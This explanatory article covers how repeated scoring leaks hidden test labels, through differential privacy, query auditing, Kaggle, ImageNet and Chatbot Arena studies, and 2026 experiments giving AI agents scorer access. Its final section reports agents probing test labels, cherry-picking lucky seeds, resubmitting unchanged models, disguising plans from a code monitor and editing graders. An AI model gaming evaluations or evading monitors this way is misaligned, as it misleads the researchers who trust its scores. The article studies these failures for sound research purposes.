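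| Answers, each with ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced theorem, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 |

Both columns are upper limits, so an organiser can use whichever is smaller. Simple addition is better for up to 34 answers.

A total of 27 is far better than 100, but it is still worthless as a guarantee to patient 417, because it allows the odds to change by a factor of about 600 billion. The theorem no longer rules out a submitter learning the outcome, though this doesn't prove that one could. To keep the total at 1 across 1,000 answers, the service would have to limit each answer to 0.001 by simple addition, or about 0.0058 by the advanced theorem. Even at 0.0058, the typical noise in an accuracy score on 1,000 patients would rise from one percentage point to about 17. Larger holdouts need less noise,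 because each patient has less effect on the score.

Other definitions of stability also limit how much one record can affect an output, but Dwork and colleagues point out that the earlier ones don't combine the way differential privacy does. If a submitter runs several procedures that are stable under those definitions, choosing each after seeing the last result, the combined procedure may not be stable at all. With differential privacy, an organiser can add up the privacy loss over a long series of adaptive queries and stop when it reaches a chosen limit. Even this approach requires the service to keep a running total across queries.

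### Comparing each submission with earlier ones

The natural repair is history-aware review, which judges each query together with all the earlier ones. A simple version refuses any file that differs from an earlier file in fewer than 50 predictions. This would stop Bob from sending G after F, but he can get the same information from four files that are all far apart. Let A and B be separate groups of 50 patients, neither of which includes patient 417:

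| File | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original | 712 |
| Original with the predictions for A changed | 690 |
| Original with the predictions for B changed | 694 |
| Original with the predictions for A, B and patient 417 changed | 673 |

Changing A lowers the number of correct predictions by 22 and changing B lowers it by 18, so changing both should leave 672. The last file has 673 correct predictions, so the changed prediction for patient 417 is right. Any two of the four files differ in at least 50 predictions.

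To catch a leak, the reviewer must work out what all the answers imply together. Database researchers call this query auditing. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe the auditor's task as deciding whether a new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal something. An offline auditor examines a finished transcript and can detect a leak only after it has happened, while an online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives.

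The necessary calculations can be very hard. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that, with yes-or-no records, even deciding whether a given set of exact counts determines anyone's record is coNP-hard. No known method for such a problem is fast in every case. An auditor can use shortcuts, but a submitter who finds combinations that a shortcut misses can exploit them.

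A strict auditor limits what any submitter can learn, without having to judge their motives. If Alice submits F, improves her model and then submits G, the auditor will refuse G just as it would refuse Bob's second file. Some honest submitters therefore lose useful feedback.

### When a refusal gives away the answer

Even a perfect calculation leaves another problem, because the submitter can see when the auditor refuses. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim gave an example in *Simulatable Auditing* in 2005. A database holds three numbers, and its auditor refuses a query only if the answer would reveal one of them exactly. A user asks for the sum and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses.

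The largest number must be at least 5, since otherwise the three could not add up to 15. If it were more than 5, the auditor would have allowed the answer, because it would not show which of the three numbers was the largest or what the other two were. The auditor refused, so the largest number must be exactly 5. All three numbers are therefore 5, and the refusal has revealed the entire database.

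The same thing can happen to the hospital's 1,000 outcomes. Suppose the service reports how many patients in a chosen group returned, but refuses whenever that number, together with its earlier answers, would reveal someone's outcome. The submitter picks one patient, Carol, and asks about her paired with each of the other 999 patients in turn.

If neither patient in a pair returned, the true count is 0, and if both returned, it is 2. Either count would reveal both outcomes, so the auditor refuses to answer. If only one returned, the count is 1, and the auditor allows it because either patient could be the one. The auditor therefore refuses exactly when the two outcomes match, so the submitter learns from each response whether they do. After 999 queries, the submitter has sorted the patients into groups of 820 and 180. Most patients don't return to hospital within a month, so the group of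 180 must be the ones who did.

The submitter now knows all 1,000 outcomes, although the auditor checked the full history every time and never released a number that determined anyone's outcome. The auditor's mistake was to use the true answer when deciding whether to refuse, because each refusal then revealed information about the outcomes.

Simulatable auditing removes this leak. The auditor uses only the new query and the earlier queries and answers to decide whether to refuse. The submitter already has all of these and could predict the decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. Because the auditor can't use the true answer to make this decision, it must consider every possible answer that is consistent with the earlier ones and refuse if any would reveal too much.

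As a result, the auditor refuses many questions unnecessarily. In the example with three numbers, it must refuse to give the largest number even when that number is 9 and would reveal nothing exactly. In the hospital example, it must refuse every question about Carol and another patient, because the count might be 0 or 2.

A scoring service that applied the rule strictly would refuse every submission, including the first. Any submission might be entirely correct, and a score of 100% would reveal every label. The auditor can't rule this out in advance.

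Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim therefore also proposed a more lenient, probabilistic test, in which the auditor refuses only if the answer is reasonably likely to greatly change what the submitter should believe about some record. They showed how to apply it to sums. A first submission is extremely unlikely to be entirely correct, so such a test wouldn't have to block it. But the auditor needs a realistic model of how the records are distributed and of what the submitter already knows. If the submitter knows more than the auditor assumes, the auditor may release an unsafe answer.

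Later researchers have tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditing method whose refusals disclose nothing and which handles several kinds of question together, including sums, maximums and minimums. According to the paper, the main reason to audit is to give users as much information as possible. The answers an auditor does give can be exact, whereas a differentially private service adds noise to every score.

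### Separate accounts and shared answers

A history is useful only if it contains all the relevant queries. Many services keep a separate history for each account, so Bob can submit F from one account and G from another. Each history then contains one query, and even a sophisticated auditor can only review F and G separately.

Larger attacks are just as easy to split across accounts. The majority vote described earlier needs 1,000 random lists, which 200 accounts can submit in one day at five submissions each. The lists are independent, so the accounts don't need to communicate until someone collects the scores and builds the final submission. If a service allows each account a total ε of 1, simple addition gives 200 accounts acting together a total of 200. Sending the answers to different people gives the patients in the holdout no extra protection.

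Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to enforce limits on individual users (*The Everlasting Database*, 2018). Determined users can create false accounts or work in groups, and a service has no practical way to check whether someone chose a query based on earlier answers. In July 2026, AI agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board to pool what they had learned about an automated scorer, according to Greenblatt's summary of an investigation with the evaluation organisation METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

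Competitors can cooperate without deceiving anyone. They read one another's published solutions and start from whatever scored well. A team that has made only three submissions may be building on hundreds of scores that other people received. Checking identities would make false accounts harder to create, but teams would still depend on one another's scores.

Each holdout therefore needs a single history of every answer given about it, to any submitter. This history captures leaks spread across accounts, but it also makes all submitters share one allowance. A single team can use up the allowance by sending thousands of queries, and an auditor may refuse a newcomer's first submission because of what other submitters have already learned.

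Woodworth and colleagues deal with the shared allowance by charging for queries and using the money to collect new data. They guarantee accurate answers across the entire sequence of queries, so the service doesn't need to know who sent which query or whether anyone adapted their queries to earlier answers. Most queries cost a small fee, which falls as the total number of queries grows. A query that shows the current data has become unreliable too early costs much more, and that fee covers replacing the data.

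Someone who fixes M queries in advance will, with high probability, pay at most in proportion to log M. A person or group whose queries depend on earlier answers will pay at most in proportion to √M, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 therefore doubles the maximum payment for the first kind of user and raises it about tenfold for the second. The pricing scheme works only if the organiser can keep buying fresh examples from the same population.

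## What repeated submissions have done to competitions and public benchmarks

The majority vote and label probing show how much a submitter can overfit the hidden test set by making the best possible use of every answer. In 2019, overlapping groups of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how close ordinary submitters had come to this worst case and found much less overfitting than the theory allows.

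### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's competition format makes it possible to test for adaptive overfitting. During a competition, entrants see scores for only the public part of the test set, without being told which items these are. The final ranking depends on the private part, for which entrants see no scores until the competition ends. If the split is random and entrants have overfitted the public items, their public scores should be consistently higher than their private scores.

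Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a contest about detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the split between public and private test data had not been properly random.

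Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers also examined the top 10% separately. The table shows their results for the four accuracy-scored competitions with the most submissions. For comparison, it also gives the rise that a majority vote would produce if one submitter had made all the submissions and the labels were coin tosses.

| Competition | Submissions | Public test items | Majority vote, in points | Public minus private score, top 10% |
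|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 11.8 | close to 0 |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 19.6 | about 1 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 48.6 | about −1 |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 3.3 | close to 0 |

The researchers then calculated how often a random split of the same test items would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In most of these competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common in the top 10% and least common among first submissions, when teams had the least opportunity to adapt.

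Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible. Choosing the top 10% by public score favours lucky submissions even if nobody adapts. Many teams also use the same standard software, so chance raises or lowers their scores together. With test sets this large, even a gap of a fraction of a point is statistically significant.

The average gap across a competition's submissions was usually within two points either way and roughly symmetric around zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. One was the robot contest, another had only 90 public test items, and two had private test sets of 209 and 100 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but all came from brain recordings of just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

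The other 86 competitions used different scoring measures and looked similar, but the researchers didn't have the data to calculate margins of error for them. An average over thousands of submissions also can't reveal a single cheat, because one perfect score like Whitehill's would barely change it.

### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Academic benchmarks often have no private portion to check scores against. By 2019, researchers had worked intensively for almost ten years on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and had often tuned their models on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr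 in a similar period and asked crowd workers which ones showed the intended object.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, the researchers divided the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how far the old score exceeds the model's true score on the population the original images came from. The distribution gap is the difference between that true score and its true score on the population the new images came from, which may be harder. Sampling error was only about one point, too small to explain the drop.

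The adaptivity and distribution gaps are impossible to separate for a single model, so the researchers compared models from different years. Newer models had more years of tuning on the test images behind them. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more than the older models when tested on new images. In fact, the models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least, and the ranking hardly changed. The new scores closely followed two straight lines:

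- CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7
- ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A CIFAR-10 model that scores 90% on the reused test set therefore gets about 79% on the new images, and one that scores 95% gets about 88%. A five-point gain on the reused test set corresponds to a gain of more than eight points on images no developer had seen.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to harder images. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, differing in how many of the crowd workers had agreed that an image showed the intended object:

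| Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

All the images were correctly labelled, yet the choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points, so small differences in selection can cause a drop as large as the one observed. Those differences don't fully explain the drop, because workers had selected the original images at almost the same rate (71%) as the images in the version with the largest drop.

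The experiment also can't rule out adaptive overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. To detect that, the researchers would have needed a second random sample from the original population, and they knew of none. Kaggle's private test sets are samples of this kind, and scores on them show no large uniform drop, although the tasks are different.

### Similar models and short memories

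One possible reason for the small gaps is that the models people submit make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. On average, pairs matched in this way on 85% of images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have matched on 62%.

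If a test set happens to contain unusually many images that suit one model, those images will also suit close variants of that model, so testing the variants adds few new chances of a misleading score. For models fixed in advance with an accuracy of 75.6%, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Taking the observed similarity between models into account allows about four times as many.

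That is a large number of models, but the calculation doesn't cover adaptive submissions, which need a bound that covers the whole tree of possible submissions. Mania and colleagues proved that if a small enough set of representative models closely resembles all the possible submissions, the worst error can grow with the fourth root of the number of queries instead of the square root. They did not measure whether real developers' possible submissions are that similar.

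Limited memory could also protect a test set. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, considered submitters who gradually forget old scores. If two versions of the same developer received different scores at first but identical ones since, each new score multiplies the difference between what they know by a factor λ, which is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, ten more scores reduce the difference to about a thousandth. Eventually the difference is too small to affect any decision, and both versions send the same submissions. Branches of the tree of possible submissions therefore merge, and the tree stops growing.

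For such a submitter, a service can keep the error on t queries to about √(K × log t / n), ignoring constants and smaller factors, where

K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

K is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 458 when λ is 0.99, so the protection weakens quickly as memory improves. A submitter with perfect memory has a λ of 1 and can adapt without limit.

Zrnic and Hardt proved a related result for submitters who are anchored to their first impressions, so each new score influences them less than the one before. Psychologists have documented both habits in people, but the theorems describe idealised submitters, and the paper doesn't estimate λ for any real researcher. Other proposed explanations include the number of answer classes, discussed earlier, and the idea that a submission with a short description can't store much about the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested the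 latter idea on AI agents.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, gave developers another way to benefit from repeated scores. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. Visitors keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed holdout, but a rating still depends partly on luck.

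Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels and could then publish the score of just one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. If a developer publishes only the highest rating, it will on average be too high even if all the versions are equally good, just like the best score among many random lists.

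To see how much luck mattered, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different labels. The two copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer can still gain from that noise by picking the highest of several ratings. The margins for the two copies were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high on average.

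The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulations, although their summary gives about 100 points for ten versions and their main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is lower than the 21 points calculated above, probably because Arena assumes more votes per model, which make each rating more precise.

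Arena also pointed out that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, because the luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over. New votes would not remove an advantage gained by choosing the version that visitors really preferred, but Arena considers helping developers find their best model a legitimate use of the site. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response, posted on social media, ignored the question of cherry-picking. He also thought that hiding the other versions' scores deprives the public of useful information about how well a company builds models.

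Developers who test more versions also collect more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. If it does apply, new votes won't correct the model's rating, because the model would have become better at pleasing Arena's visitors. Only people who took the rating as a measure of general quality would be misled.

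Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The researchers say only a few companies seemed to know about private testing. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

After the dispute, Arena promised that if it had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's policy in force from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private versions, and Arena shares the results only with them. Arena now treats every score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive,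 however many versions the developer tested.

### ARC's hundred reused tasks

In September 2024, ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI competition, warned that the small private set of ARC-AGI-1 created a risk of "probing for information by making frequent submissions". It had already lowered its daily submission limit. Chollet and colleagues later described how teams could learn about the hidden tasks, intentionally or not, by noticing which changes raised their scores. With about 10,000 scores released by the end of 2024, they considered this a substantial risk.

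The published results do not show that repeated submissions inflated scores, but they allow a rough check. The winning program of 2024 solved 53.5% of the reused tasks and 56.0% of a different hidden set of 100 tasks introduced that year. The 2020 winner solved 20% of the reused tasks and 17% of the newer set. If four years of scores had inflated results on the reused tasks, the 2024 program should have done worse on the newer ones, but it did slightly better. However, scores on two sets of 100 tasks can easily differ by as much as 14 points by chance, and the organisers had not matched the sets for difficulty, so this check could have missed a sizeable amount of overfitting.

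*ARC Prize 2025* reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions in the 2025 competition on the successor, ARC-AGI-2, but their live scores came from tasks that did not decide the winner. The organisers tested the tasks on people and divided them so that average human accuracy on the public and hidden sets differed by no more than one percentage point. This makes a gap between a program's public and hidden scores easier to interpret.

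*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system tuned on the 120 public evaluation tasks, where it scored 76.1%. It scored 72.9% on hidden tasks that had played no part in its development. The paper presents the three-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The gap could also be due to chance, and with so few tasks the true gap could be several points larger.

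ARC Prize now plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between scores on the public tasks and on the "semi-private" tasks, the hidden set it uses to test commercial models. Developers can study the public tasks, so their models should score higher on them. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to them. The gap could also narrow because scores on both sets are approaching 100%.

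*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the interactive version that followed, which has only 25 public environments, meant mainly as a demonstration. The hidden environments are deliberately harder and different in kind. This makes tuning a system on the public set less useful, but the gap between public and hidden scores no longer measures overfitting, because the two sets differ in difficulty.

### Submitters who don't behave like the competitors of 2019

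The reassuring studies describe people who built image classifiers or entered Kaggle competitions in the 2010s. Kaggle competitors had little reason to exploit the public scores, since the private scores decided who won. People have more reason to exploit a public score when it is the result they want to publicize, as when a company wants to announce that it has the top-rated chatbot.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. But Kaggle already limits how often teams can submit, so its records can't show what would happen without a limit. The researchers also restrict their main conclusion to overfitting that occurs "naturally in regular machine learning workflows".

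A deliberate attacker can avoid the protection that similar models provide. One way is to submit random lists of yes-or-no predictions. Any two of these lists are both right or both wrong on only about half the items, as they would be if their errors were independent. Another way is label probing, which works even though the submitted files are extremely similar.

The limits of human memory don't protect a hidden test set, because a simple script can log every score. In the majority vote, the first score counts as much as the thousandth. If the service allows it, a program can also send far more submissions than a person would have the patience to prepare.

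But automation doesn't always make submissions less alike. Mania and colleagues also studied a program that searched for neural network designs on CIFAR-10, using earlier results to choose what to try next. In a random sample of 20 designs it had tried, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. For models fixed in advance, that similarity would allow about ten times as many tests as the standard calculation allows. The program could only choose among variations on one kind of network, whereas an AI agent that writes its own code has far more freedom.

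## What AI agents do with repeated access to a scorer

An AI agent can write code, train models and send submissions for days, and it can log every score it receives. In 2026, several groups of researchers gave such agents repeated access to hidden test sets. Some agents recovered test labels without being asked to. Others got hundreds of rounds of feedback and still ended with measured scores close to their true scores.

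### Nine agents and an unlimited scorer

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong language model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the goal is for the strong model to outperform it anyway. People may face a similar difficulty in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

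The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It measures how far the student gets from the teacher's accuracy towards the accuracy it would reach with correct labels:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

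The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, so every label had two possible values. The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents could send predictions for the test examples to a remote server as often as they liked, and the server returned the PGR each time. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but the agents shared findings and code.

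Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned the test set into a validation set. They report no score on a fresh sample of chat comparisons, so it is unclear how far 0.97 exceeds the winning method's true score.

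### Probing the least certain predictions

The agents had everything label probing requires: a list of test examples, two possible labels for each, and a score that changed with every correct answer. Wen and colleagues found that the agents estimated their confidence in each prediction, picked the five they were least sure of, and recovered the labels for those five by probing.

An agent gains more from its queries by probing predictions it is unsure of. If it is 99% sure of a prediction, and its confidence is accurate, a probe will correct a mistake only 1 time in 100. If it is 51% sure, a probe will correct a mistake 49 times in 100, so five such probes add about 2.5 correct predictions on average.

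Five labels account for very little of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With 1,000 test examples and the accuracies of 60% and 80% used above, 2.5 more correct predictions would raise the PGR by about 0.013. An agent could have continued with more labels, five at a time, but the researchers don't report how often this happened. It is more worrying that the agents worked out the attack themselves and that it would have worked on every other label too.

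### Choosing lucky seeds

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same method gives a slightly different model with each seed. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best PGR, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

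Suppose any two seeds produce models that are equally accurate in general but disagree on 100 of 1,000 test examples. Their scores would typically differ by about one percentage point by chance. The best of 20 such models would score about 1.3 points above the average through luck, without being more accurate in general. If the teacher and ceiling are 20 points apart, that adds about 0.07 to the PGR.

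Some seeds do produce better models, so part of a winning seed's lead may be real. It is also hard to know how much of the luck carries over to the next generation, because the new model learns from its predecessor's outputs and won't reproduce all of the predecessor's lucky guesses. But the best seed's score is a poor estimate of how well the method works, since anyone who runs the method again can expect an ordinary seed.

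Using many seeds can be legitimate. One of the agents' other methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 models with different seeds and combined their predictions, which reduces the effect of luck. Using many seeds becomes a hack when an agent picks the model with the best test score, because that model may have scored best by luck.

### Shortcuts that survive a fresh test

The agents also found patterns in the data that let them skip the research problem. In the mathematics task, which required judging whether answers were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. In the coding task, agents grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct solutions. Agents also ran the code against tests they had written, which gave them the labels directly.

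The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used the most common answer or ran the code.

Unlike adaptive overfitting, these shortcuts can work just as well on new examples. Wen and colleagues tested agents on familiar examples and on ones that were harder or came from different sources, and the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on both. A fresh sample would expose a recovered label or a lucky seed, but not a rule that happens to hold throughout the dataset.

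### How well the methods transferred

Because the agents had found many shortcuts in mathematics and coding, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search. They then applied two methods from that search to the other tasks, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

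Labels recovered from the chat test don't help on a mathematics problem, and there is no reason to expect a seed that was lucky on one dataset to be lucky on another. The 0.94 on mathematics is therefore good evidence that the best method was a real improvement. The drop to 0.47 on code doesn't measure how inflated the chat score was, because a method can also depend on features of the data or the models. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, and Wen and colleagues point out that these were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

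The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. They suspect the problem was their crude way of asking the model for its preferences, a single choice between A and B. Repeated scoring may have favoured methods that suited the original data, but we can't tell from this trial whether that or something else explains the result.

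### Agents on a submission budget

Wen and colleagues suppressed the hacks only when they limited submissions very severely, for example to about ten across hundreds of hours of work. At any limit they considered practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same hacks. The researchers don't give results for each limit.

An agent can recover five labels with six submissions, one baseline and five probes, so a cap of ten still allows it. The cap presumably worked because agents had better uses for so few submissions.

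*AutoMark* (2026) describes this kind of budgeting in more detail. Agents designed watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as the output of a language model, and a private grader scored the designs. In one run with GPT-6 Astra, the first agent had 11 submissions and used ten of them in about four hours on one scheme and eight variants of it. The next eight agents built 15 new schemes and tested them without the grader before making the last submission. The researchers later submitted the 15 unused schemes themselves, and all passed the grader's verification.

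In another run, Opus 5 had four submissions in the first phase and used them all on one scheme. After two rejections it changed a calculation, then resubmitted the same code with an updated description. In the second phase, each agent had a single submission, and all 12 submissions were different schemes. These are only two runs, but in both, having few submissions led agents to do more of their testing elsewhere.

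### Submitting models instead of predictions

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the agents' control over individual predictions. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small language models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. An agent submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran it on test questions the agent never saw, then returned a score for each of three to five benchmarks and a combined score. Because the agent didn't know the text of a question, it couldn't easily change the answer to that question alone.

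A language model monitor read the code before training and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data. After the runs, another monitor divided the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, into chunks and scored each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any chunk scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole log. Each run produced one method. Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) that involved cheating.

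Some of the 39 fall into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.
- In ten cases, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In eight cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved the code.

Resubmitting the same model can raise its score because the scoring is partly random. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The best of ten random scores is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a loop that promotes the highest-scoring version can easily promote a lucky one. Reviewing each query alone can't catch this, because each submission is legitimate by itself and is suspect only because the same model was submitted before. One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 re-runs became a reported result.

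The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and some agents wrote down what they were doing. An agent that didn't write down its reasons would be harder to catch.

Other researchers are now testing monitors of this kind. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, in which a monitor reads an agent's complete log and has to identify the commands the agent used to cheat. In one example, an agent edits the grader so that it keeps the best seed instead of the average. In another, an agent forces its predictions to match the test set's known, equal split between classes. Someone who saw only the final predictions would find a balanced list, which an agent could also produce without cheating.

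### Good scores on the wrong target

Even without cheating, the winning scores in the August study were probably too high, because each was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, so they also tested the winners on benchmarks not used in the search. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method on the leaderboard did better on these benchmarks than the untrained model.

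That success seems to depend on using several benchmarks at once. When the researchers scored a team on a single benchmark for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two similar benchmarks that the team had not used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and fell 11.9% below the starting point on the other. The researchers then repeated the experiment with three teams working on harmful requests, each scored on a different benchmark. Each team's winning method improved on its own benchmark but, on average, barely improved on the others.

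The winning models had learned to do well on one benchmark's style of question, while the researchers wanted better behaviour in general. This may not be adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, because the agents never saw the test questions and the models might do equally well on new questions of the same type.

The evaluator also had a pass-or-fail check for lost abilities, which rejected a method only if its drop on some ability test was too large to be chance. On the instruction-following test, which had 200 questions, this allowed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods did worse on that test, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points, close to the limit. This could happen even if the agents never searched for the limit. If methods that sacrifice some ability score higher on safety, choosing the highest-scoring method that passes will favour methods near the limit.

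### Hundreds of queries with little overfitting

Bertran, Roth and Wu's June 2026 study found much less trouble. They gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying gene-expression data, judging the tone of film reviews, recognising images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, generating images, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and predicting text. In each round, an agent trained a model and received its score on a validation set. That set was a holdout in the sense used so far, because its examples were not in the agents' workspace. The researchers kept a second set of the same size, which no agent could query.

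Bertran and colleagues gave agents a neutral prompt: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." Some agents went through several hundred rounds, but the scores on the two sets stayed close throughout on all eight tasks.

The agents tried different network designs, training schedules and settings, and the improvements carried over to examples they had never been scored on. Substantial overfitting was possible, because the smaller validation sets had only 5,000 examples. A majority vote of 300 random lists would raise the score on 5,000 yes-or-no labels by about eight points, but the agents did nothing like that.

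*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta of agents that compete in old Kaggle competitions, supports this finding and offers an explanation for earlier, less reassuring ones. Similar agents had seemed to overfit during long searches, since choosing their final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

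The new system kept the same data split throughout, hid the labels, scored every entry outside the agent's workspace and used a separate set to choose the final entry. On average, it ranked above 81.5% of competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier problem was noisy scoring caused by bugs, changing data splits and lucky seeds, not memorisation of the data. Because the ranking continued to rise, any overfitting that remained was too small to cancel the gains.

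### Learning from one bit at a time

Bertran and colleagues also ran their tasks with a scorer that returned only whether a model had beaten the best one so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, a scoring method that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. In three runs of each version per task, the agents that received this one bit per query did as well as those that received full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. The researchers suggest that agents mostly choose between approaches that differ so much that the exact score hardly matters.

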